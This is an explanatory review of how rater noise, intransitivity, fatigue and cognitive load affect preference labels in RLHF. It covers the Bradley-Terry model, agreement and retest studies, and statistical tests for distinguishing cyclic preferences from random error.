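# Intransitivity, fatigue and cognitive load as sources of noise in human preference feedback for reinforcement learning

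## What does reward learning assume about a human comparison?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system against a reward that software learns from human judgements. Most of those judgements are comparisons, in which a person, called the rater, looks at two of the system's outputs and records which is better. The recorded answer is called a preference label. Developers use RLHF for goals that are easy to recognise but hard to write down. For example, nobody has a good equation for a helpful answer or a clean backflip, but most people can say which of two attempts comes closer.

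*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, describes RLHF as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a raw language model into a usable one. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF covers what no program can check, such as tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify. Some developers now have a language model do part of the comparing, but a good comparison is still one that matches what a person would prefer.

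People's judgments vary. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C, and then C to A. The same rater may judge differently late in a working session, or choose less consistently when both answers are long and technical. How much this matters depends on how labels are interpreted in training, which in most RLHF is determined by a statistical formula from the 1950s.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

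The usual recipe for language models follows *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations that contractors had written, then had raters from a pool of about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 preference labels. Because a ranking puts the responses in a single order, its labels cannot form a cycle, even if the rater would have produced one by judging each pair separately.

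The team then trained a reward model to give each response to a prompt a single score, with higher scores for the responses that raters preferred. They started with a fine-tuned language model of 6 billion parameters, removed its final word-predicting layer, and trained the rest on data covering 33,000 prompts.

In the last step, the team trained the policy, which is the language model treated as a rule that gives each possible output a probability. The policy responded to prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raised the probability of high-scoring ones. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point. Without one, training tends towards over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the responses get worse.

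Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write this step as a trade between reward and distance from the starting model. If τ is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(y) ∝ π_start(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

where r(y) is the score of output y. (Papers often write β for this weight too, although it has nothing to do with the β of a choice model.) For two responses to the same prompt, training therefore multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ). With τ at 0.5, a score gap of 1 multiplies the ratio by about 7, and a gap of 2 by about 55. So the sizes of the gaps matter, as well as the order of the scores.

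*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had earlier applied the same loop successfully to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a program's behaviour. They could prefer either clip, call them equal, or decline to compare them, which removed the pair from the data. An answer typically took three to five seconds. The reward model scored each moment of behaviour, and a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments. Collecting comparisons, refitting the reward model and training the policy all ran at the same time, so new clips came from an improving policy. Most of the tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour.

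### The Bradley-Terry model

Both projects needed a rule that connects scores to labels, and both used the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two options, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The scale β multiplies the score difference to give the log odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing A to the probability of choosing B.

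Suppose that r_A − r_B is 2.2 and β is 1. The log odds of picking A are then 2.2, so the rater picks A about 90% of the time. Halving β lowers the log odds to 1.1 and the probability to about 75%. The difference in quality between the options is the same, but the rater's choice is less reliable. As β approaches zero, the probability of picking A approaches 50%. When β is very large, the rater nearly always picks the option with the higher score.

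Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) that a thing makes a somewhat different impression each time a person considers it. A may seem better on one occasion and B on another, and the share of judgements for each shows how far apart they lie on a psychological scale. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, explain how this idea leads to the Bradley-Terry model. Each option has a true strength, which the rater perceives with a random error added. The rater then chooses the option with the higher perceived value. Thurstone assumed the errors were normally distributed. If they instead follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that describes the largest of many random values, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. The two versions usually fit data about equally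 well. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928 for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

In this derivation, β is inversely proportional to the spread of the errors in a rater's impressions, so halving β means doubling that spread.

Fitting a reward model means running the formula backwards, from labels to scores. Most implementations set β to 1 and adjust the reward model to make this quantity, the log loss, as small as possible on average:

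loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

When two answers' scores differ by 2.2, the loss is 0.11 if the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer and 2.31 if the rater chooses the other. Each label changes the gap in proportion to the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater did not choose, so the expected label widens the gap in proportion to 0.1 and the surprising one narrows it in proportion to 0.9. If nine labels in ten favour the higher-scoring answer, these changes cancel and the gap stays at 2.2. The fitted gap therefore reflects how often raters chose each answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove more generally that if some set of scores can reproduce the true choice probabilities, minimising the loss recovers those probabilities for the pairs that raters compare.

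Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, which is harmless. Doubling every score while halving β also changes no prediction, and this is more serious because a careful rater facing two similar answers then looks the same in the labels as a careless rater facing two very different ones. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that one cannot estimate β without calibration questions for which the true reward is already known, and few real tasks come with such questions.

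### Why scores rule out a cycle

Preferences are transitive if a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If the rater instead prefers C to A, the three preferences form a cycle and are intransitive. Because a rater's answers to the same question can vary, "prefers A to B" has to mean that the rater would choose A more than half the time if asked repeatedly.

If each option has a single score, majority preferences cannot form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The logistic function exceeds one half only when its input is positive, so a majority prefers A to B only if r_A − r_B > 0. A cycle would need r_A − r_B, r_B − r_C and r_C − r_A all to be positive, but they always sum to zero. The same argument applies to Thurstone's version and to any other rule that compares one number per option. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry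 model*, give rock-paper-scissors as the clearest case that no set of scores can reproduce.

The Bradley-Terry model requires much more than the absence of cycles, because it also requires the odds to multiply. If a rater favours A over B by 9 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1, the odds for A over C must be 27 to 1, or 96%. A rater who chose A over C only 80% of the time would have transitive preferences but would still contradict the model. For nine responses, the model must produce all 36 pairwise probabilities from eight free parameters, since only the differences between the nine scores matter.

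When a rater labels each pair only once, a cycle is weak evidence that their preferences are cyclic. In the example just given, a rater who answers each of the three questions once will produce a cycle by chance about 5% of the time. With three equally good options, this rises to 25%. Hamilton and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model, the two possible directions of a cycle are always equally likely. A real cyclic preference would favour one direction, but showing this takes repeated choices and a statistical test.

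### The assumptions inside the formula

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, lists four assumptions of the model: preferences are transitive, a single number represents reward, preferences depend only on score differences, and comparisons are independent across pairs. It notes that these assumptions often fail in practice. This section groups them by what they require of the rater.

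The formula requires each output to have one stable score that does not depend on which rival it is compared with or when the question is asked. Such scores cannot represent intransitive preferences, which form a cycle, even if every label matches a settled preference. Raheja and Pochhi attribute cycles to comparisons in which different attributes dominate, such as accuracy in one pair and style in the next. Kaufmann and colleagues take a more general doubt from psychological research: people often construct a preference while answering, so it can change with how the question is asked. In that case, no stable score exists beforehand for the labels to measure.

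Reward learning also assumes that one scale, β, applies to all raters, times and pairs. Psychologists recognised early that this was a simplification. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compared a version of the law of comparative judgement in which the scatter of impressions differs between stimuli with one in which it is the same for all, and described a criterion for choosing between them. Reward models normally use the equal-scatter version without such a check. Fatigue, a change in judgement with time or the number of tasks done in a session, can make the scale vary over time. Cognitive load, the demand that a task or a second task done alongside it places on working memory and attention, can make the scale vary across pairs. The same person may have very different values of β when comparing two short jokes and two long legal arguments. If β drops from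 1 to 0.5 for the harder pairs, a fit that holds β at 1 will estimate a reward gap of 2.2 as 1.1.

Finally, the errors have to be independent, so that a mistake on one comparison doesn't change the likelihood of a mistake on the next. Fatigue can also violate this assumption, since a tired rater's mistakes will cluster at the end of a session. The InstructGPT team found strong correlation among the comparisons from a single ranking task. When the team shuffled individual comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data, so the team processed all pairs from a prompt as one unit instead. This is limited evidence about raters' errors, because each response appears in several pairs, and repeated training on the same text can cause overfitting even if the errors are independent.

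### Random error, uneven error and systematic shift

Random label error occurs when a rater has a settled preference but by chance picks the other option. The error rate depends only on the gap in value between the two options. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of these errors. If each label is right 75% of the time, the majority of nine independent labels is right about 95% of the time.

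Uneven error also favors neither option, but its rate varies by rater, hour or kind of pair. With enough labels, the better option in each pair is still chosen more often, but how large its lead appears depends on who answered and under what conditions.

A systematic shift pushes many labels in the same direction. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that raters favour assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to check without outside help. Averaging does not remove this shift, and a larger dataset only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

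Fatigue and cognitive load could each cause uneven error or a systematic shift, depending on whether a strained rater answers more randomly or falls back on a shortcut such as picking the longer response. Researchers have added corrections to the formula for random answers. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so the modelled error rate never falls below 5%, whereas in the plain formula it approaches zero as the gap grows. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) estimates, for each rater, the probability that an answer follows the Bradley-Terry model at all. This accounts for uneven error between raters, but not for a rater whose reliability falls during the day, because the probability is fixed for each rater. Both corrections treat bad answers as random, so a systematic shift that many raters share would enter the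 fitted scores as if it were a preference.

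## How consistent are the preference labels that people give?

Correcting for random answers requires knowing how often raters give them, but published datasets seldom include that number. Most report agreement, which is how often different raters give the same answer to the same comparison. Far fewer report test-retest consistency, which is how often one rater gives the same answer when shown the same comparison again. Only test-retest consistency isolates a rater's own noise, because agreement also falls when raters have different preferences.

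Suppose each rater has a settled preference on every pair and reports it correctly 90% of the time. If one rater answers the same question twice, the answers match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The same is true of two raters who share a preference. Two raters with opposite preferences match only when exactly one of them answers incorrectly, which happens 18% of the time. If two raters hold opposite preferences on a fifth of the pairs, their overall agreement drops to 69%, while each rater's test-retest consistency stays at 82%. Someone who saw only the 69% and assumed that all raters shared the same preferences would estimate the error rate at 19%, nearly twice the true rate of 10%.

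Test-retest consistency has weaknesses too. A rater who remembers the first answer may repeat it, and a rater whose taste has changed will look noisy. The measure also doesn't detect systematic shifts, since a rater who always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent.

### What an agreement rate means

Two raters who choose between two options by coin toss agree 50% of the time. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore 23 points above chance, out of a possible 50. Researchers often report this ratio, (observed − chance)/(1 − chance), as kappa, which here is 0.46. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and also works with graded scales and missing answers.

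The agreement expected by chance depends on which answers raters can give and how often they give each one. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students labeled 720 pairs of responses, with two students per pair and "no preference" as a third option. They chose the first response 43% of the time, the second 37% and neither 20%, so chance agreement was about 36%. Their actual agreement was 59%, or 81% if "no preference" counts as a match with any answer. Chance agreement was much higher in *PairPref* (2026), at 97.77%, because two raters checking test material put nearly all their answers in one category. They actually agreed 97.75% of the time, so kappa was about zero.

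### How much do raters agree?

Early language-model projects found agreement rates of about 72% to 77%. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's work on summarising Reddit posts, raters agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons and researchers agreed with each other on 73%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced its training data and 77.3% among a separate group, though it describes a screening test only for the first group.

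In the summarisation project, agreement between researchers depended heavily on how difficult the comparison was. They agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy and about 80% when one was a human-written reference. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion can bring out a detail that one person missed, but it can also lead one person to defer to another.

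The same project found that taking the most common of three raters' labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. This is close to the 78% expected if everybody shared the same preferences and each answer had an independent 17% chance of contradicting them. But the same rise would appear if nobody made mistakes and a random 17% of people had the opposite preference on each pair, so agreement rates alone cannot distinguish errors from differences in taste.

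Recent agreement figures are no higher overall and vary with the task. Raters agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 pairs in *TaP* (2025). Experts in *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from real occupational tasks, agreed 71% of the time when comparing two pieces of work from their own field, and spent over an hour on the average comparison. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.52 among three raters for replies to people with dementia. Raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) who passed both attention checks agreed only 56% of the time about which of two arguments was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.118.

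Some published values are much higher because the datasets' makers removed disagreement before measuring it. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected three to five labels per pair on a scale from −3 to 3. The raw labels had a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped pairs where those three still differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) selected labels in much the same way for *HelpSteer3-Preference* and report 0.890 for over 40,000 pairs. Keeping the three closest of five labels would raise kappa even if all five were random, so these values are weak evidence of how consistent the raters were.

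### Asking the same rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a rare direct measurement of how consistently people judge language-model responses. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called the response they preferred much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

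The sample is small, so the margin of error on the 68% is about 11 points either way, and it is larger after accounting for each person having judged several comparisons. The gap between 74% and 59% could be due to chance. The answer scale also included "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been switches to a tie rather than reversals.

Even an exact figure of 68% could have two different explanations. People may have chosen their usual favourite 80% of the time on every pair, or they may have had firm preferences on 36% of pairs and chosen at random on the rest. A reward model should learn moderate score gaps in the first case, and a mixture of very large gaps and no gaps in the second. Telling the two cases apart requires more than two answers per pair.

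People agreed with themselves no more often than the summarisation raters agreed with each other, but the tasks and the treatment of ties differ too much to conclude that taste explains little of the disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev's data give that conclusion some support. Their students chose between responses and also rated each one separately on a five-point scale. The preference implied by a student's two ratings matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, about as often as two students' direct choices matched each other. After correction for chance, students agreed with themselves somewhat more than with each other, with a kappa of 0.50 against 0.40. The difference in format between rating and choosing may account for some of the students' disagreement with themselves.

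Raters can be much more consistent on other tasks. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) describes an instructor who used a rubric to re-score answers he had marked seven years before. His two sets of scores had a kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.79 to 0.83 between different graders. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. Agreement between raters was low, with alphas from 0.33 to 0.61. This suggests that each rater applies a stable standard but that standards differ between raters, although the one-point margin is lenient, since two random ratings would fall within it about half the time.

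Some studies use "consistency" to mean agreement between different raters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured a human consistency baseline by showing a pair in one order to one rater and in the reverse order to another, so that nobody could answer from memory. The result therefore mixes each person's noise with differences between people.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

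Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether a label reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in 1964 that many people answered the same political question almost at random when asked again months later. They divide raters' responses into four kinds:

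- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something.
- A **constructed preference** is a judgement that the rater forms on the spot from whatever stands out.
- A **measurement artifact** comes from a failure of the process, such as a misread response or a misunderstood scale.
- A **genuine preference** reflects the rater's real values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

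Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, which contains people's scores for chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

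The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, compared with 20% of pairs overall, so the raters who contributed most of the pairs must have been more consistent than the rest. The paper also reports an average difference of 23.7 points across all 683 PRISM pairs. This is hard to reconcile with 80% of them differing by less than 15 points, because the remaining pairs would then have to differ by nearly 60 points on average.

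The PluriHarms observations come from 100 people but only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a consistent rater should have scored them differently. The other three pairs are a better test of consistency because their prompts had equivalent meanings. In those pairs, the two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of the 281 observations and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

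The team classified 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given exactly the same exchange scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, which the team counted as a non-attitude. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team called this a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

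The 57% share of non-attitudes refers to these 44 inconsistent cases, not all labels. Because the team selected the cases for their inconsistency, they can't be used to estimate a test-retest rate either. The classification also depends on how the researchers read the content. They treated large swings on a greeting as a sign that no preference existed, but a careless click would produce the same numbers. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that it varies with content and wording.

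Someone who picks A on 75% of occasions may have a weak preference for A, which is what the Bradley-Terry model represents. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but they object that the same formula would also assign scores to answers with no preference behind them and to changes caused by wording or presentation order.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The two averages should have been similar if inconsistency were only random error around a shared judgement. Part of the gap could come from the limits of the scale, though, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but removing any sizeable group of raters would also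 flip some close verdicts. The paper leaves open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

All of these data are ratings, while most RLHF uses pairwise choices. A person can become stricter between sessions and lower every score without changing which of two responses they prefer. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, found that raters agreed more in their pairwise choices than in their ratings on a five-point scale, where extreme scores made up 10% of one person's ratings and 81% of another's. Dsouza and Kovatchev, however, found no clear advantage for pairwise choices. Because these findings differ, the 20% from PRISM can't be converted into an error rate for preference labels.

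### Why do raters disagree?

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined disagreement between raters in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of responses. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs. Raters preferred opposite responses in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where every preference was slight. Before any filtering, kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

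The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes. A pair could have several.

| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear or incomplete request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

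Disputes over when and how a model should refuse a request were also common in MultiPref. Over 75% of disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. The last row of the table counts responses with flaws that one rater may have missed or taken less seriously than another, so it does not measure rater mistakes directly.

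Unclear criteria can also make raters disagree. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could be consistent and still disagree with the other, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that asking either rater the same question again would not reveal the difference.

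*Diverging Preferences* provides strong evidence of how common disagreement is, but weaker evidence of its causes. The researchers inferred the causes from the text, and a difference they found there, such as length, may not have decided anyone's choice. They also didn't ask raters to repeat their judgements. Someone who preferred the short answer on Monday might have preferred the long one on Thursday, so what looks like a difference in taste may partly be a constructed preference. The work on PRISM follows individuals over time, but covers ratings and a small set of repeats. Together, the two studies make it likely that both taste and personal noise are substantial in open-ended comparisons, but they don't show how large each is.

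### Treating disagreement as noise

Extra labels average out random errors, but not differences in taste. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, more labels only make a majority for A more certain. Training on the majority label then discards the minority's preference. Training on every label keeps the 60–40 split, but a Bradley-Terry model turns it into a score gap of about 0.4, the same gap it would learn if every person chose A 60% of the time.

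Zhang and colleagues found that reward models barely distinguished pairs on which raters disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. One model, trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 scores, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed and 1.34 points apart when raters had substantial preferences in opposite directions. A model that predicts a distribution of scores for each response was better at detecting contested pairs.

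Discarding contested labels can also remove useful information. In the summarisation project, filtering out low-confidence labels or the raters with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model and generally made it less accurate. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that selecting for high agreement can leave comparisons from which a model learns only superficial differences.

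Having raters repeat a small share of their comparisons would help to separate noise from differences in taste. If equally reliable raters all had the same preferences, they would agree with each other as often as they agree with their own earlier answers on the same pairs. Lower agreement between raters would suggest that they want different things or understand the question differently.

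## How can a true preference cycle be told apart from random error?

A rater with a perfectly consistent ranking will still produce cycles by making occasional mistakes. Suppose the ranking is A, then B, then C, and each of the three comparisons has an independent chance e of a label error. Two of the eight possible sets of answers form a cycle:

- A over B, B over C and C over A takes two correct answers and one error, which has probability (1 − e)²e.
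- B over A, C over B and A over C takes two errors and one correct answer, which has probability e²(1 − e).

If a rater has a consistent ranking but gets each comparison wrong independently with probability e, the probability that a triple is cyclic is e(1 − e). This is 9% at a 10% error rate and 16% at a 20% error rate, and it reaches its maximum of 25% when the rater flips a coin. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, obtain the same rate for a tournament in which the better player wins each match with a fixed probability.

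The direction of the cycles doesn't show whether a preference is truly cyclic either. If a rater with no cyclic preference makes errors 10% of the time, one direction is still nine times as common as the other (8.1% against 0.9%). The Bradley-Terry model avoids this imbalance because its errors become rarer as the gap between two options widens. Birnbaum (2021) points out in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that error alone can produce a lopsided count, which some researchers have taken as evidence of real intransitivity.

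### Counting cycles

The classic measure of a single rater's consistency comes from Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the method of paired comparisons*. The rater compares every pair in a set, and the researcher counts the circular triads, which are triples whose three answers form a cycle. There is no need to inspect each triple. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others, so an option with s wins accounts for s(s − 1)/2 such triples. Subtracting these from the total number of triples leaves the cycles. For n options, where option i has sᵢ wins, the count is

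T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

For example, suppose five options have 4, 2, 2, 2 and 0 wins. One option beats the other two in 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 9 of the ten triples, so there is one cycle, among the three options with 2 wins each.

The largest possible count is n(n² − 1)/24 when n is odd and n(n² − 4)/24 when n is even. Dividing T by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, ζ, which is 1 when there are no cycles. For a rater with a fixed ranking and a 10% error rate, the average ζ falls from 0.82 with five options to 0.75 with nine, and approaches 0.64 in very large sets. A rater who chooses by coin flip averages 0.30 with nine options.

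A high ζ can also hide unreliable answers. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models as judges, describes a method that draws a new random ranking each time. Every run would have a ζ of 1, although the rankings would be unrelated. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) proposed using transitivity to check raters because repeating questions takes time and money. But random answers are transitive in 75% of triples when raters must choose one of two options, and in 48% when they may also call the options equal. Amidei concluded that the check doesn't suit tasks that force a choice.

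Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, have a more basic objection to counting cycles, which is that the count does not measure how far a person's answers are from a perfect ranking. Suppose a person prefers the larger of any two integers from 0 to 101, with one exception. If the exception is preferring 0 to 2, their answers contain one cyclic triple, made up of 0, 1 and 2. If it is preferring 0 to 101, they contain 100 cyclic triples, one for each number in between. In both cases, changing one answer would give a perfect ranking. The problem also appeared in the paper's experiment on gambles, where data sets that fitted a transitive model contained from 0 to 55 cyclic triples out of 200, and the two that did not fit contained 29 and 46.

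Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, used a different measure, the smallest number of answers that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking. This number is 1 in both of the integer examples. It still can't show whether the odd answer was a slip or a settled preference, because that requires asking the rater again.

### Two tests for repeated choices

Let P(A,B) be the probability that a rater picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A,B) and P(B,C) are both at least one half, then P(A,C) is also at least one half, so the rater's majority choices cannot form a cycle. This condition is consistent with a person having one fixed order of preference and sometimes departing from it by mistake. Amos Tversky tested it in a 1969 experiment on gambles.

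Regenwetter and colleagues use an example to show why failing this test does not prove that a preference is cyclic. Jim, a graduate student, offers his advisor a choice between two meeting places at a time, drawn from the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). He offers each pair 30 times, and she picks A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times, so her majority choices form a cycle. She always picks the place nearer to where she teaches that day, so her order of preference is transitive on any given day but changes during the week. It is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays.

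Bob, another student, has an advisor who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. These choices pass the test of weak stochastic transitivity, but no timetable could explain them. Under any timetable, whenever the advisor ranks C above A, he must also rank B above A or C above B, because otherwise his order would be A, B, C. Each of those happens 10% of the time, so he could pick C over A at most 20% of the time, but he does so 30% of the time.

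The general form of this limit is the triangle inequality:

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1

The left side is 1.1 for Bob's advisor, which breaks the limit, and exactly 1 for Jim's advisor, which doesn't. The condition must hold for any choice of options as A, B and C.

The triangle inequality follows from what Regenwetter and colleagues call the mixture model, which assumes that a person always answers from some transitive order, but that the order may change from one answer to the next. P(A,B) is then the total probability of all the orders that rank A above B. With five options or fewer, choice probabilities fit the mixture model exactly when they satisfy every triangle inequality. With more options, they must also meet other conditions. Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality do not imply each other, as Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) note in *Benchmarking Large Language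 Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*. The Bradley-Terry model implies both, so a clear failure of either counts against it.

Researchers see only a sample of a rater's choices, which is a serious problem when responses are nearly tied. If a rater finds three responses equally good, their majority choices across the three pairs will form a cycle 25% of the time, whether they compare each pair three times or 301 times. A proper test therefore has to check whether the choices fall further outside the limits of transitive preference than chance would explain. Regenwetter and colleagues also criticise the usual practice of forcing a choice, because a person who is indifferent cannot say so.

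### Different causes behind the same percentages

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum objects that both tests use only the percentage for each pair and ignore which answers occurred together. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes a person whose answers form a cycle in every session, in one direction 66% of the time and in the other 34%. This person's percentages are almost the same as those of Jim's advisor, who never has a cyclic preference. Birnbaum (2021) adds the opposite case, a person with one fixed order of preference who makes more errors on one pair than on the others. That person's percentages are exactly the same as those of Bob's advisor.

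| What the person does | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates among three transitive orders | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Passes |
| Always has a cycle, in one direction 66% of the time | 66% | 66% | 34% | Fails | Passes |
| Has one transitive order, with 10% errors on two pairs and 30% on A against C | 90% | 90% | 70% | Passes | Fails |
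| Has each of the two cycles a third of the time and a transitive order otherwise | 67% | 67% | 67% | Passes | Passes |

The third row matters most for fatigue and cognitive load, which can make error rates uneven. A person with the fixed order A, B, C breaks the triangle inequality only if the error rate for A against C is higher than the other two error rates combined. This should be unusual, since the best and worst options are normally the easiest to tell apart, but it could happen if the rater made that comparison at the end of a long session. With the error rates in the table, 25% of the rater's triples would be cyclic, the same share as for someone choosing at random.

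### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum instead measures the errors directly. In the true-and-error model, a rater's true preferences may be transitive or cyclic, and they stay fixed during a short session but may change between sessions. Each answer has a chance e of contradicting the true preference, and e can differ between questions.

To estimate e, the researcher asks each question twice in the same session, with other questions in between. The two answers differ when exactly one of them is an error, so

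reversal rate = 2e(1 − e)

A reversal rate of 18% therefore means that e is 10%. If the true order is transitive and all three comparisons have the same error rate, the expected share of cycles is e(1 − e), which is half the reversal rate. A rater who reverses 18% of answers should produce cycles in 9% of triples by error alone, and only a clear excess over 9% would suggest a cause other than random error.

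The same calculation gives a rough benchmark for language-model responses. In the small retest of ChatGPT answers, 32% of the choices changed. If random error caused all of those changes, e would be 20%, and about 16% of triples would be cyclic even if no rater had a cyclic preference.

Repeating all three questions gives stronger evidence than repeating one. If e is 10%, a rater with a true cycle will give that cycle twice in a session 53% of the time, while a rater with a transitive order will give the same cycle twice about 0.7% of the time.

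The full test uses all 64 possible combinations of answers to three questions asked twice. The researcher estimates three error rates and the probabilities of eight true preference patterns, two of which are cycles. After checking that the model fits the data, the researcher refits it with both cycle probabilities set to zero. If the fit becomes clearly worse, a mixture of transitive preferences and random errors cannot explain the data.

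### Are repeated answers independent?

The mixture model and the true-and-error model both allow preferences to change, but they differ on when. To test the mixture model, Regenwetter and colleagues assume that every answer is an independent draw from the same set of preference orders. In the true-and-error model, Birnbaum assumes that only the errors are independent.

Jim would never see a cycle if he asked his advisor all three questions on the same day, but he would see one a third of the time if he asked each question on a day picked at random. Transitive preferences can therefore produce no cycles or many, depending on how quickly they change relative to the time between questions.

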